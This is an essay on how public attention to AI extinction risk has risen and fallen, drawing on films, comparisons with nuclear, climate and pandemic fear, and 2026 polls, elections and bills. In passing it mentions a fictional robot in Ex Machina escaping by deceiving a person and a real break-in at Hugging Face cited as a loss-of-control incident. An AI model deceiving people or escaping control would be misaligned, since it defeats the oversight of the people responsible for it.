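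The Future of Life Institute made the short video *Slaughterbots* with Stuart Russell to win attention and support for a ban on autonomous weapons. It shows swarms of tiny drones hunting down politicians and students. The video drew millions of views, but killer robots did not regain their earlier prominence in the news.

Even a hugely successful film may not start a wave of attention. Fast and Horvitz found that the link between AI and science fiction in the *New York Times* was strongest in the early 1990s. Pintér (2026), who cites this finding in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of research on science fiction and AI, thinks the likely reason is *Terminator 2*, a great success in 1991. But the newspaper's coverage of AI was shrinking in those years, so the film may have changed how journalists wrote about AI without getting them to write about it more.

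*The AI Doc* is the best recent test, because campaigners built so much around it. Its director, Daniel Roher, was about to become a father and asked researchers, critics and company bosses what kind of world his child would live in. Silverstein (2026), in *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, describes the audience at the Sundance festival half laughing and half gasping when Sam Altman calmly said that he was not scared and was expecting a child too. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc* page offers viewers a discussion guide and asks them to join a movement. (The centre's founders appear in the film.)

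Few people saw *The AI Doc* in cinemas. It made $1.27 million in American cinemas, according to The Numbers, half of it on the opening weekend. That is probably a little over 100,000 tickets, a tiny audience compared with that of the *AI 2027* video.

The centre announced the Netflix release on 15 September in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026), a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation post. In *What Are the Odds?*, a column for the conservative site RedState, Becker (2026) hinted that the timing was deliberate, since a senator had just proposed a "kill switch" bill for AI. But the film had taken three years to make, and streaming services usually set release dates well in advance. Netflix probably gave the film a much larger audience, but the wave of attention had already started by then.

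Effects smaller than a wave of attention are easier to find. In *Consumers’ reaction to sci-fi as a source of information for technological development*, Messeni Petruzzelli, Mora and colleagues (2024) studied *Black Mirror*, a British series whose episodes usually depict the possible consequences of a new technology. They compared how much people engaged with each technology on Twitter before and after the episode first aired. Engagement changed significantly in most cases, and the number of related patents filed per day changed significantly in some.

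This is reasonable evidence that television can affect what people discuss, but the reported "significant variation" need not mean an increase. Patent applications usually take months to prepare, so a quick change in filings would be hard to attribute to an episode. Many of the technologies in *Black Mirror*, such as implants that record memories, also have little to do with AI catastrophe.

### A reason to run the story

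A film can give journalists an occasion to cover AI risk even if few people watch it. *Transcendence*, the news peg for Hawking's article of May 2014, did badly at the box office. In October 2026, Democracy Now! used Roher's film *The AI Doc* (2026) to introduce an interview about AI-driven hacks, most of which happened after the film's release. In the interview, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology argued that companies and countries will stop racing once they fear a shared loss more than losing to each other.

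The Hollywood strikes of 2023 probably gave journalists a better occasion to write about AI than any of that year's films. Screenwriters stopped work in May and actors in July, partly because they feared that studios would use AI to write scripts and copy performers' faces and voices. Famous people were on picket lines for months, and the story had a clear conflict. But the dispute was about jobs and pay, so it drew attention to present harms and gave journalists little reason to discuss extinction.

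*The Day After* provides the strongest evidence that the coverage of a film can matter as much as the film itself. The American network ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. Estimates of its audience range from over 80 million (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986, *Before and after the day after*) to about 100 million (Overpeck, 2012, *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*).

The argument began weeks before the broadcast. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons, obtained early copies and organised viewing parties. Conservatives attacked the film before seeing it. According to Overpeck, members of one doctors' group alone appeared on more than 150 television programmes and 100 radio programmes around the time of the broadcast.

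Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film aired and the same people again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient to them, and they rated their chances of surviving it lower. They felt less able to do anything to prevent it, but were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities. Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched the film, so Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that the publicity had contributed to its impact.

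They may be right, but other events could also explain the changes among people who didn't watch. Three days after the broadcast, the Soviet Union walked out of missile talks in Geneva, which was frightening news in itself.

The film had much less effect on people's views on policy. Overpeck cites a George Washington University poll in which support for a freeze was unchanged, and another in which support for President Reagan's nuclear policies rose. Hotlines for distressed viewers were mostly quiet. Six months later, one high school student said the film would influence their first vote, while another said he and his friends had discussed it for a few days and then got tired of it.

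Trippenbach and colleagues believe that the film did affect opinion and policy. They argue that a drama about nuclear war could succeed where warnings about AI have struggled because viewers in 1983 knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and many millions still remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. But the polls suggest that even with this advantage, a film watched by 100 million people barely changed what they wanted the government to do.

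### More worried and less convinced

Researchers have measured the effects of *The Day After Tomorrow* more precisely. In this 2004 film, global warming shuts down an ocean current and causes an ice age within days.

Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, questioned people at a cinema in Norwich, England, before the film and again as they left. Of the 404 who started, 301 completed both parts. Their average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale, a small effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation, and 61% of viewers didn't change their answer. Viewers also became more worried about radioactive waste and the loss of species, so the film may have made them more anxious about the environment in general.

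However, viewers also came out thinking they were slightly less likely to experience climate change in their lifetimes. The average fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale. A month later, Lowe and colleagues held discussion groups with 11 people in all. Some had started recycling more, but one said the feelings "fade" as daily life takes over.

A larger German study, *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004), found the same loss of belief. It surveyed 1,118 cinema visitors in six cities before and after the film, and matched 101 of them to telephone interviews about four weeks later. The table shows how many of those 101 people gave each answer.

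| Answer | Before | Just after | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change is very probable | 48 | 30 | 33 |
| Protecting the climate is expensive, but necessary and affordable | 55 | 67 | 46 |

A month later, most of the doubt about climate change remained, but the new view of its costs had disappeared. These figures are rough because they come from only about a hundred people, although the full sample's views shifted in the same directions right after the film.

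The viewers' doubt is odd because only about one in ten dismissed the film as pure fiction. Reusswig and colleagues suggest that viewers expected climate change to mean slow warming that would mostly harm distant countries. The film showed them sudden cold in rich countries, and they became less sure what climate change was, but it did not reduce their willingness to act.

In the United States, Leiserowitz ran two nationally representative surveys, a week before the release of *The Day After Tomorrow* and four weeks later. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) reports that the film considerably affected how its viewers perceived the risks of global warming. But people who choose to see a climate disaster film may differ from those who don't, so some of the difference in their risk perceptions could have existed before they saw it.

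Nobody seems to have run a comparable study on a major film about AI. If the climate results apply to AI, a good thriller about machines taking over might make people a little more worried for a few weeks, but also make the real danger seem less likely.

### Two presidents at Camp David

A film could matter a great deal by changing the mind of one powerful person. Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David about a month before the public did and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023) argues that the film contributed to Reagan's later turn towards arms control and so made the world safer for a time.

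Overpeck finds no immediate change in Reagan's foreign policy. He still insisted on placing new missiles in Europe and wanted faster research into a shield against Soviet missiles. He told the public that the film showed nothing people didn't already know. A film can make a leader more determined to prevent a disaster without changing his view of how to prevent it.

A similar episode involving AI also took place at Camp David, where President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* one weekend in 2023. In the film, a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine. Fortune (2023) quotes Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who watched it with him, as saying that "if he hadn't already been concerned", Biden now "saw plenty more to worry about".

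Reed implied that Biden was already worried, so his remark doesn't support the common retelling that Tom Cruise inspired Biden's executive order on AI. Biden had joined a White House meeting with the heads of AI companies in May, two months before the film came out. Fortune also reports that his cabinet and his science advisers had each discussed AI at two meetings before the order. The film may have made the danger more vivid to him, but there is no sign that it changed the order.

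### The argument over the Terminator

Researchers have complained for years that killer robots give people the wrong idea about AI risk. In the *Terminator* films, a military computer becomes self-aware, decides to destroy humanity and sends out armed humanoid robots. Bostrom and Russell argue that a very capable system with the wrong goal could be dangerous even without robots, hatred or consciousness. Someone who has learned about AI risk from the films may therefore feel safe as long as chatbots have no bodies and seem friendly.

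Trippenbach and colleagues add that film clichés make an AI takeover seem like a superhero villain's plot instead of a subject for serious policy debate. According to Pintér, Isabella Hermann has a different objection. She argues that conscious machines on screen distract people from surveillance, biased systems and the exploitation of workers. The Guardian's *Black Mirror’s pessimism porn won’t lead us to a better future* (2025) criticizes the series for its gloom about technology in general.

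*The AI Doc*, which uses interviews instead of robots, has also drawn criticism. The linguist Emily Bender, who appears in it, regrets how it turned out. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) call the film a vehicle for "hype of the doomer-booster variety", arguing that people who fear AI and people who promote it both exaggerate its power.

Defenders of these films reply that people need some picture of a danger nobody has experienced. Luke Goode, another researcher Pintér discusses, accepts that such stories distort the technology but thinks they help ordinary people take part in debates about it. Some films also come close to the real argument for AI risk. The Entity is software without a body, and the robot in *Ex Machina* escapes by deceiving a person who trusts it.

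The complaint also assumes that audiences believe what they see. Hughes and Kitzinger ran 20 focus groups in Britain on genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. Pintér reports that participants often mentioned science fiction, but many did so jokingly or critically, as shorthand for views they already held. Kitzinger later argued that scientists use science fiction as an alibi, because blaming films for the public's fears lets them avoid answering those fears.

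Surveys suggest that science fiction and fear of AI are connected, but not in a simple way. Pintér summarises three from the United States:

- Liang and Lee surveyed 1,541 adults in 2015. People who watched more science fiction were moderately more afraid of robots and AI, even after allowing for differences such as age.
- Young and Carpenter surveyed 1,000 people in 2013. Fans of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and viewers of frightening series such as *Terminator* were more opposed than viewers of *Star Trek*.
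- Brewer and colleagues found that watching science fiction did not by itself predict support for AI. Fans who followed technology news were more supportive, and fans who often talked about technology were less so.

None of these surveys can show that films cause fear, since anxious people may enjoy frightening films. But Brewer and colleagues give the clearest evidence that people draw on films when they talk about AI. About 11% of their respondents referred to science fiction when they discussed AI, such as the Terminator and HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

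This shared vocabulary may also differ between countries. Curran and colleagues compared American and Chinese newspaper reports on AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in 2016 and found that the Chinese press treated the program less as a threat. They think one reason is that Chinese science fiction has no tradition of AI apocalypse. The Chinese government's enthusiasm for AI and its control of the press could also explain the difference.

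## Does AI risk follow the pattern of nuclear, climate and pandemic fear?

Public attention to nuclear war, climate change and pandemics has risen and fallen. Attention to AI risk looks most like attention to nuclear war, which returned several times, usually with scientists among those raising the alarm. But most Americans eventually stopped thinking about nuclear war, so attention to a danger can return repeatedly without staying higher afterwards.

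### Nuclear war

The first wave of nuclear fear followed the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945. Meyer writes in *How to Save the World* that it lasted only a few years, until people in the West came to fear the Soviet Union more than nuclear war.

Fallout, the radioactive dust from nuclear tests, revived public fear of nuclear weapons. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, describes how American tests in 1954 spread ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and caused illness and death among Japanese fishermen. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago the next year, and by 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive substance from the tests, was showing up in wheat and milk. That year 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem.

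In September 1963, the US Senate ratified a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. By 1965 only 16% of Americans still named war, and the subject soon dropped off the list. The number of magazine articles about nuclear weapons, which had surged in 1954, fell steeply after 1963. A student peace group that had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions drew 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded.

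Yet the United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it. Boyer gives several reasons why people stopped worrying. The treaty looked like progress, and underground tests produced no images for television. Nuclear strategy was left to a few specialists whose language outsiders could hardly follow, and young activists moved on to civil rights and Vietnam.

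Boyer also concedes that people had some reason for relief, because the superpowers were getting on better. The number of weapons grew, but the chance that someone would use them probably fell. Whether attention changed more than the danger did, as Downs would expect, depends on which of these is used to measure the danger.

Nuclear fear returned in the late 1970s. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* attributes this to contamination from nuclear power plants, the revival of the Cold War, and the end of the Vietnam War, which freed peace groups to campaign against nuclear weapons again. Ronald Reagan then won the presidency on a promise to spend more on the military. In June 1982, between 750,000 and 1 million people demonstrated in New York, according to the International Disarmament Institute. Many of them wanted both superpowers to freeze their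 nuclear arsenals.

Powell (2023) averaged American poll results for each year in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*. The share of people who thought nuclear war was likely or inevitable peaked at 40% in 1982, a year before the television film *The Day After*, and fell to 22.5% by 1991. The averages combine questions about different periods, from the next few years to any time at all, so only the broad trend is reliable.

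The freeze movement faded partly because it got some of what it wanted. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* reports that support for higher military spending fell from 61% to 16% between 1981 and 1985, and that Reagan went back to arms control. Meyer thinks such waves usually end this way. He explicitly disagrees with Downs, arguing that people don't simply get tired of a danger but stop mobilising when governments seem able to manage it, even if the problem is far from solved.

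Some of the institutions lasted much longer than the public's interest. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which the US government made independent in 1961, survived for more than three decades before the State Department absorbed it. Meyer points out that such bodies keep arms control on the government's agenda but also reassure the public, and so protect the arms race from protest.

Public attention to nuclear weapons did not stay high. FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016) found that they ranked "exceptionally low" among Americans' concerns.

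### Worried, but busy with other things

Polls about nuclear war in the 1980s closely resemble recent polls about AI. In December 1983, 60% of Americans said they worried "a lot" about nuclear war. But in polls that year that asked for the country's main problem, an average of only 9% named something related to nuclear war, and far more named the economy. Similarly, far more American voters in 2026 expected extinction from AI than put AI among their top issues.

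Question wording explains some of the difference, as it does for AI. In a 1981 poll that offered people a choice of descriptions, only 18% said they frequently thought and worried about nuclear war, while 47% said they were concerned but tried to put it out of their minds.

Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found that Americans' beliefs about nuclear war had changed very little in four decades. The main exception was that about 70% rated their own chances of surviving one as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. Although 77% supported a mutual nuclear freeze, most people did nothing to bring it about. The waves of nuclear fear were therefore mostly changes in how much people thought about nuclear war, not in what they believed about it.

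### Climate change

Climate change first became a major news story in the hot summer of 1988. Meadows (1995), an environmental scientist and newspaper columnist, recalled magazine covers that showed the planet in flames, and then a backlash that had begun by 1991. She gave no article counts. The wave's lasting results included the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988, and the United Nations climate convention, which they agreed on in 1992.

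Better figures are available from 2004 onward. The Media and Climate Change Observatory's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025) ranks each year by the amount of news coverage worldwide. The ten years with the most coverage are 2007 to 2009 and 2019 to 2025.

doc.surf, a weak source that appears to copy a wiki article, attributes the peak of early 2007 to a major IPCC report and Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*. It suggests that a leak of climate scientists' emails and the Copenhagen summit caused the one in late 2009. The summit failed to produce a binding treaty, many countries were in recession, and coverage stayed lower for nine years. But laws from that period survived, including Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008.

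School strikes and Australian bushfires renewed attention to climate change in 2019. That year, journalists founded Covering Climate Now (2026) to end what they called "climate silence" in the news. Coverage was highest in 2021, the year the European Union wrote its target of net zero emissions by 2050 into law.

This is the best example of a rising floor, in which attention stays higher after a wave than it was before. Coverage in 2025 was 38% below its 2021 peak but still higher than in any year from 2010 to 2018.

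However, the minimum level of climate coverage may now be falling. European newspapers covered climate change less in December 2025 than in any month since August 2016. The Media and Climate Change Observatory (2026) found that worldwide coverage in February 2026 was 31% lower than a year earlier. Grist cites surveys in which the share of Americans who heard about global warming in the media at least once a week fell from 35% in 2022 to 17%.

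Some of this decline may come from shrinking newspapers, since the observatory counts articles, not their share of all news. *The Washington Post*, for example, cut its climate team as part of wider layoffs. But the world has kept getting warmer, so attention has not risen with the danger.

### Pandemics

Before 2020, outbreaks such as SARS in 2003 and Ebola in 2014 caused intense but fairly short periods of alarm. Covid-19, by contrast, dominated public attention, and articles linking disease to the apocalypse became several times as common in the newspapers that The Conversation studied.

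Other dangers got less news coverage during Covid. The five leading American newspapers published only 297 articles about climate change in June 2020. *The Issue-Attention Cycle* (2013, since updated), an article by the Australian river-restoration group ARRC, makes the same point about the Australian bushfires. Climate change finally seemed to have escaped Downs's cycle in early 2020, but within months Covid had pushed it out of the news.

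Vaccines made Covid-19 less deadly, and the World Health Organization declared the emergency over in May 2023. Its member states adopted an agreement on preparing for future pandemics two years later, when far fewer people were following the subject.

Covid is the weakest of the three comparisons. The Conversation's count stops in 2023, so it can't show how far attention fell. Most people were also paying attention to a disease that was killing people around them, rather than to the risk of another pandemic. It made sense to pay less attention to Covid as it became less deadly, but the chance of a new pandemic did not fall.

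### Does AI meet Downs's conditions?

Downs expected the cycle mainly in problems with three features, and AI has some of them.

**Most people suffer less than a minority does.** This is true of present harms, such as sexual deepfakes or the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. It is not true of extinction risk, but it was not true of nuclear war after 1945 either, and attention to nuclear war still rose and fell. Downs's main concern was that too few people feel the problem every day to keep everyone else interested. It would be just as hard to keep people interested in a danger that nobody has felt yet.

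**The problem comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority.** AI fits this condition well because investors and some of the world's largest companies profit from building more capable systems, and many people like using them. The campaigns against SB 1047 and for a ban on state AI laws showed that those who benefit will fight hard.

**The problem is not exciting, or has stopped being exciting.** This describes AI poorly, since new models and strange incidents keep giving journalists something to write about. But those stories need not be about catastrophe, so people can lose interest in extinction risk while AI stays in the news, which is roughly what happened after 2015.

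The five stages fit about as unevenly.

| Downs's stage | What happened with AI | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Experts worry and the public hardly notices | A few small institutes worked on the problem before 2014 | Good |
| Alarm, with confidence in a quick solution | Plenty of alarm, but little sign of public confidence | Partial |
| People realise what a solution would cost | Companies and politicians argued about the cost while most voters still wanted regulation | Poor |
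| Interest declines | It declined after 2015 and again from mid-2023 | Good |
| A long twilight, with lasting institutions | Institutions survived, but the twilight after 2023 lasted less than two years | Partial |

The order is also wrong, since interest began to fall before the main public fight over what safety rules would cost.

Downs's first stage fits AI less well than it seems to, because he expected conditions to be at their worst before the public noticed. If AI is dangerous, the danger grows as systems improve, so each wave of attention has come when the danger was greater than before.

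Meyer's explanation fits some of the evidence better. He finds that protest tends to revive when a government abandons a cautious policy and shuts out its opponents, and that experts who lose an argument inside institutions turn to the public. Fear of extinction from AI rose in spring 2025, soon after JD Vance's speech in Paris, and Jan Leike and Jacob Coxon both went public after concluding that their employers were not being careful enough. But few Americans probably heard Vance's speech, and Meyer can't easily explain the decline in 2023, which began before the Bletchley summit gave people much reason to think governments had AI under control.

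### Repeated waves, a rising floor or separate alarms?

Public attention to AI risk has clearly not followed a single cycle. The four waves in twelve years could be unrelated alarms, since they began with very different events: warnings by famous people, a chatbot, a story about 2027 together with a forecast of job losses, and a resignation.

Each wave of attention to AI risk left behind people and organisations that helped to cause a later one. The Future of Life Institute organised prominent open letters in 2015, 2023 and 2025. Worry about AI during the first wave helped to create OpenAI, whose chatbot made the second wave possible. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Coxon worked at both companies before he resigned. Similarly, peace groups from the 1950s survived to join the nuclear freeze movement.

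It is harder to say whether public attention settles at a higher level after each wave. Answering this requires comparing the quiet periods, and there have been only two, from about 2016 to 2022 and from late 2023 to early 2025. No single measure covers both well.

The strongest evidence that attention between waves is rising is the Existential Risk Observatory's unprompted survey. Mentions of AI at least held steady while searches were falling, and have more than doubled since, so awareness seems to have lasted through the quiet period. Fear of extinction held up less well in YouGov's polls. The first quiet period also offers little support, since coverage of killer robots fell to a much smaller share of AI news.

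The record is therefore best described as repeated, connected waves. Awareness of the danger has probably risen for good reasons and may last, but it is unproven that attention now stays higher between waves than it used to. Larger peaks wouldn't prove this either. The 1982 rally in New York was far bigger than any American protest against nuclear testing in the 1950s, yet nuclear weapons still ended up near the bottom of the public's concerns.

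### How AI differs

AI has not caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima or Covid-19. The closest that loss of control has come to causing a disaster is the break-in at Hugging Face, which killed nobody. People who feared fallout could read about strontium-90 in their milk, but people who fear extinction from AI mostly have to rely on forecasts and trust the forecasters. This should make public attention to AI risk more fragile. It also makes the waves of attention so far a poor guide to how people would react to a serious AI accident.

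Unlike the hydrogen bomb, AI is something millions of people use every day. The closest parallel to this everyday use is nuclear power. Boyer argues that enthusiastic publicity for the "peaceful atom" in the 1960s helped to mute fear of the bomb, though his evidence is mostly speeches and articles and doesn't show what the public felt. Chatbots may have similarly muted fear of AI in 2024, but that fear later rose again while use was still growing.

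AI developers are not the first people to warn about a technology they built. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, set up an organisation within months of Hiroshima to warn the public and lobby politicians. Unlike the heads of AI companies, these scientists were not selling the technology they warned about. Some listeners suspect that the company heads' warnings are marketing.

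Fast technical change does not guarantee that AI will stay in the public eye. Nuclear weapons also improved quickly in the 1960s and 1970s, when engineers learned to put several accurate warheads on one missile, but hardly anyone outside the field noticed. Public attention depends more on how visible advances are than on how fast they come. AI companies announce most of their advances as products and want everyone to try them, so journalists get a steady supply of stories that underground nuclear tests never provided. If companies kept their best systems to themselves, AI could advance just as quickly with far less public attention.

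Most of the evidence also comes from the United States, where Downs developed his theory. ARRC cites a 2009 study that found American coverage of climate change rose and fell with storms and political events, while French coverage was steadier. The cycle may therefore be partly specific to the American press.

### What would count against these accounts?

Downs's theory explains little because it fits almost any rise and fall in attention. Its stages can last any length of time, an old problem can recapture attention, and he allowed that some problems never enter the cycle. Even his claim about the fifth stage is modest, since it says only that problems there get more attention than those the public has never discovered. Attention to nuclear war could fall almost to nothing for fifteen years and still fit that claim.

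His account would be wrong about AI if attention stayed near its September 2026 level for several years without new shocks, or if it rose and fell in step with the actual danger. AI has already not followed the order of stages he described.

The rising floor is a stricter prediction, because it requires attention in each quiet period to be higher than in the one before. The Observatory's survey can test this for awareness. Its figure for December 2025, before the latest wave, was 24%. Each survey includes only about 300 people, so a result of 20% in a later quiet year could be chance, but a result below about 17% would be strong evidence that the floor had fallen.

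## Will public attention to AI risk last through the late 2020s?

AI will probably stay in American politics for the rest of the decade, mainly because of data centres, electricity bills and jobs. Attention to extinction risk is less likely to last. Nearly everyone wants rules for AI, but very few people name AI when pollsters ask what the country's biggest problem is.

### Concern without salience

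In a Quinnipiac poll of 24–27 September 2026, about two weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, 91% of Americans called guardrails on AI important. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. Yet in an AP-NORC poll two weeks later, only 35% counted AI among the most important issues in their vote.

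Other polls from that autumn also put AI well behind the leading issues.

| Question | Leading issue | War with Iran | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September: most important problem, unprompted | The government, 30% | 7% (war in the Middle East) | 1% (all computers and technology) |
| AP-NORC, October: among the most important issues in your vote | The economy, 85% | 64% | 35% |
| AP-NORC, October: a high priority for the next Congress | The cost of living, about 80% | About 70% | About 40% (new AI laws) |
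| Gallup, October: extremely important to your vote | The economy and health care, 50% each | 47% | 30% (building data centres) |

The first row comes from Gallup's *Most Important Problem* and the third from *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026). For the last row, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) gives the order of the top three. The 50% figures come from *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) and apparently refer to the same survey.

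AI does respectably when pollsters put it on a list. About as many registered voters wanted Congress to prioritise AI laws as wanted it to investigate the Trump administration. But AI almost disappears when people have to think of it themselves. Technology never got more than 1% in Gallup's open question between January and September. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults in July, so 1% of such a sample is about a dozen people. (Gallup has no separate category for AI, and someone who fears losing a job to it may count under unemployment. The September interviews also began a week before Coxon's post.)

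An issue can score low on this question even when many people consider it serious. Only 1% named the environment or climate change in September, but 39% had called climate change a "very big problem" in April, according to Pew Research Center's chart *Money in politics, health care affordability rank as top national problems*. Money in politics came first, at 74%, but AI wasn't among the 13 problems in the chart, so we can't tell where it would have ranked. The full report, *Americans See Health Care Costs, Inflation as Big Problems Facing the Nation* (Shepard 2026), found that economic issues dominated the list.

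### Did AI move votes in November?

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Super PACs are groups that can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Well-funded super PACs had campaigned for faster AI development but struggled to turn their spending into victories.

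Data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one, according to exit polls described in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities nationally and in every closely fought Senate race opposed having a data centre built in their community. Most of these opponents voted for Democrats.

This is weak evidence that data centres won Democrats many votes. Most Republicans also opposed a local data centre, yet they mostly voted Republican. Democrats had other advantages too. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) found them eight points ahead among registered voters a month before the election. President Trump's approval was at 30%, and 44% of voters saw their vote as a vote against him. A better test would compare Democratic gains in places with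 a proposed data centre to those in similar places without one.

The super PACs' results are also hard to interpret. A group may spend most on races it expects to be close or difficult, and a politician who kept quiet about AI to avoid becoming a target wouldn't show up in a list of wins and losses.

Politicians may still act on the belief that AI moved votes. In April, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (Punchbowl News, 2026) found that only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% expected inflation to be. The exit polls give staff more reason to take the subject seriously, but their questions were about data centres, so they are not evidence that anyone voted on extinction risk.

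### What could sustain attention?

Local fights over data centres are the most dependable source of attention, because each new project gives residents something specific to oppose. Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac told EconoTimes that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". The US Energy Information Administration expects commercial electricity demand, which includes data centres, to grow by 2.8% in 2027, so the arguments over electricity are unlikely to end soon.

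The issue also appeals to both parties. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans' concern about AI's effects on the environment had grown over the previous year.

New models and incidents are more likely to draw attention to catastrophe. Axios describes a gap between most people, who find AI only modestly useful, and the people who build it, who see new models weeks before the public does. Insiders will therefore probably keep giving warnings that outsiders can't check. Most of these warnings will get little attention, as most did before Coxon's, but an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face makes the next one more likely to be noticed. Politicians responded quickly in September. Senator Chris Murphy called AI development a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Representative Ted Lieu renewed his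 push for an AI kill switch.

Large job losses would probably raise AI's salience the most, because people already vote on the economy. Only 1% of Americans named unemployment as the most important problem in September 2026, so concern about it has plenty of room to grow. Such concern can grow quickly. In Gallup's polls, mentions of economic problems rose from 38% in January 2008 to 77% that November, during the financial crisis. But people who lose their jobs to AI might blame the economy or the government, and their anger wouldn't necessarily make them think about extinction.

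The political calendar should help sustain public attention to AI risk for a while. From January 2027, Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings on AI and summon company executives. The 2028 presidential campaign will start soon afterwards, and campaign groups and industry donors now have a reason to spend on the subject. But an election can also crowd out talk of extinction, as the 2024 campaign did.

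A permanent regulator would keep officials working on AI after the public had lost interest. It might also reassure people that someone was dealing with the problem, as arms control agencies did during the Cold War.

### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would require of companies.

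| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

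The September wave led to detailed bills, but none is law, and only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican backer. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. President Trump, who opposed a slowdown in September, could also veto a bill, and Democrats would need two thirds of both chambers to override him.

Even a bill that passes might do little before the next election. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in the spring of 2027, they would begin in the autumn of 2028.

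In November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asked for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

The plan has much in common with the SAFE AI Act, which might help the bill's supporters claim that the industry can accept it. The overlap also gives opponents an easy reply. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Critics said much the same when Sam Altman asked for licences in 2023. The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the rules would be bad, since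 a rule can protect both the public and a large company.

The public might stay more interested if an AI safety bill fails in Congress than if it passes, because a blocked bill leaves campaigners with a grievance and a named opponent.

### What could wear attention down?

Other crises are the most obvious threat to lasting public attention to AI risk. War in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% of answers to Gallup's open question in February 2026 to 8% in April, while immigration fell from 20% in February to 8% in May. Mentions of the war then fell to 3% by July before rising to 7% in September. If attention to a war can fade that quickly, attention to an AI warning that harms nobody is unlikely to last longer.

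Khatib reports that petrol prices rose by 9.1% in September alone and that energy cost 20.4% more than a year earlier. Such increases may leave people with less time to worry about superintelligence, while also giving them a reason to resent a data centre that might raise their electricity bill.

Fatigue could be a particular problem in the next few years because *AI 2027* and Coxon's post both gave dates. If nothing terrible has happened by 2030, many people will conclude the alarm was false. This would be unfair to Coxon, who didn't say catastrophe was certain, but few people will check his wording.

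Getting used to AI may have a smaller effect. Fear of AI rose in 2025 and 2026 while use was still growing, although it is hard to stay afraid of a tool that helps with everyday tasks such as preparing a presentation.

People worried about AI also disagree about what to do. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed both a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence, but many who want the moratorium have never thought about the ban. Others want a kill switch, licensing or a short delay between models. Companies that oppose all of these measures can wait while their critics argue, and their super PACs can try again in 2028.

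Partisan division makes agreement harder. Since 2023, fear that AI will end humanity has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov now finds that 61% of liberals have this fear, compared with 44% of conservatives.

One possible reason is that people worry more about a technology when the party they oppose is in power and promotes it. This fits Saad's finding that in October 2026 Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. If this explanation is right, a Democratic victory in 2028 may leave some liberals less worried and some conservatives more worried. The other possibility is that AI is becoming a lasting partisan issue, as climate change did in the United States. That would make a strong federal law less likely, but it might prolong attention, because a party that adopts an issue keeps talking about it.

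### What to watch for

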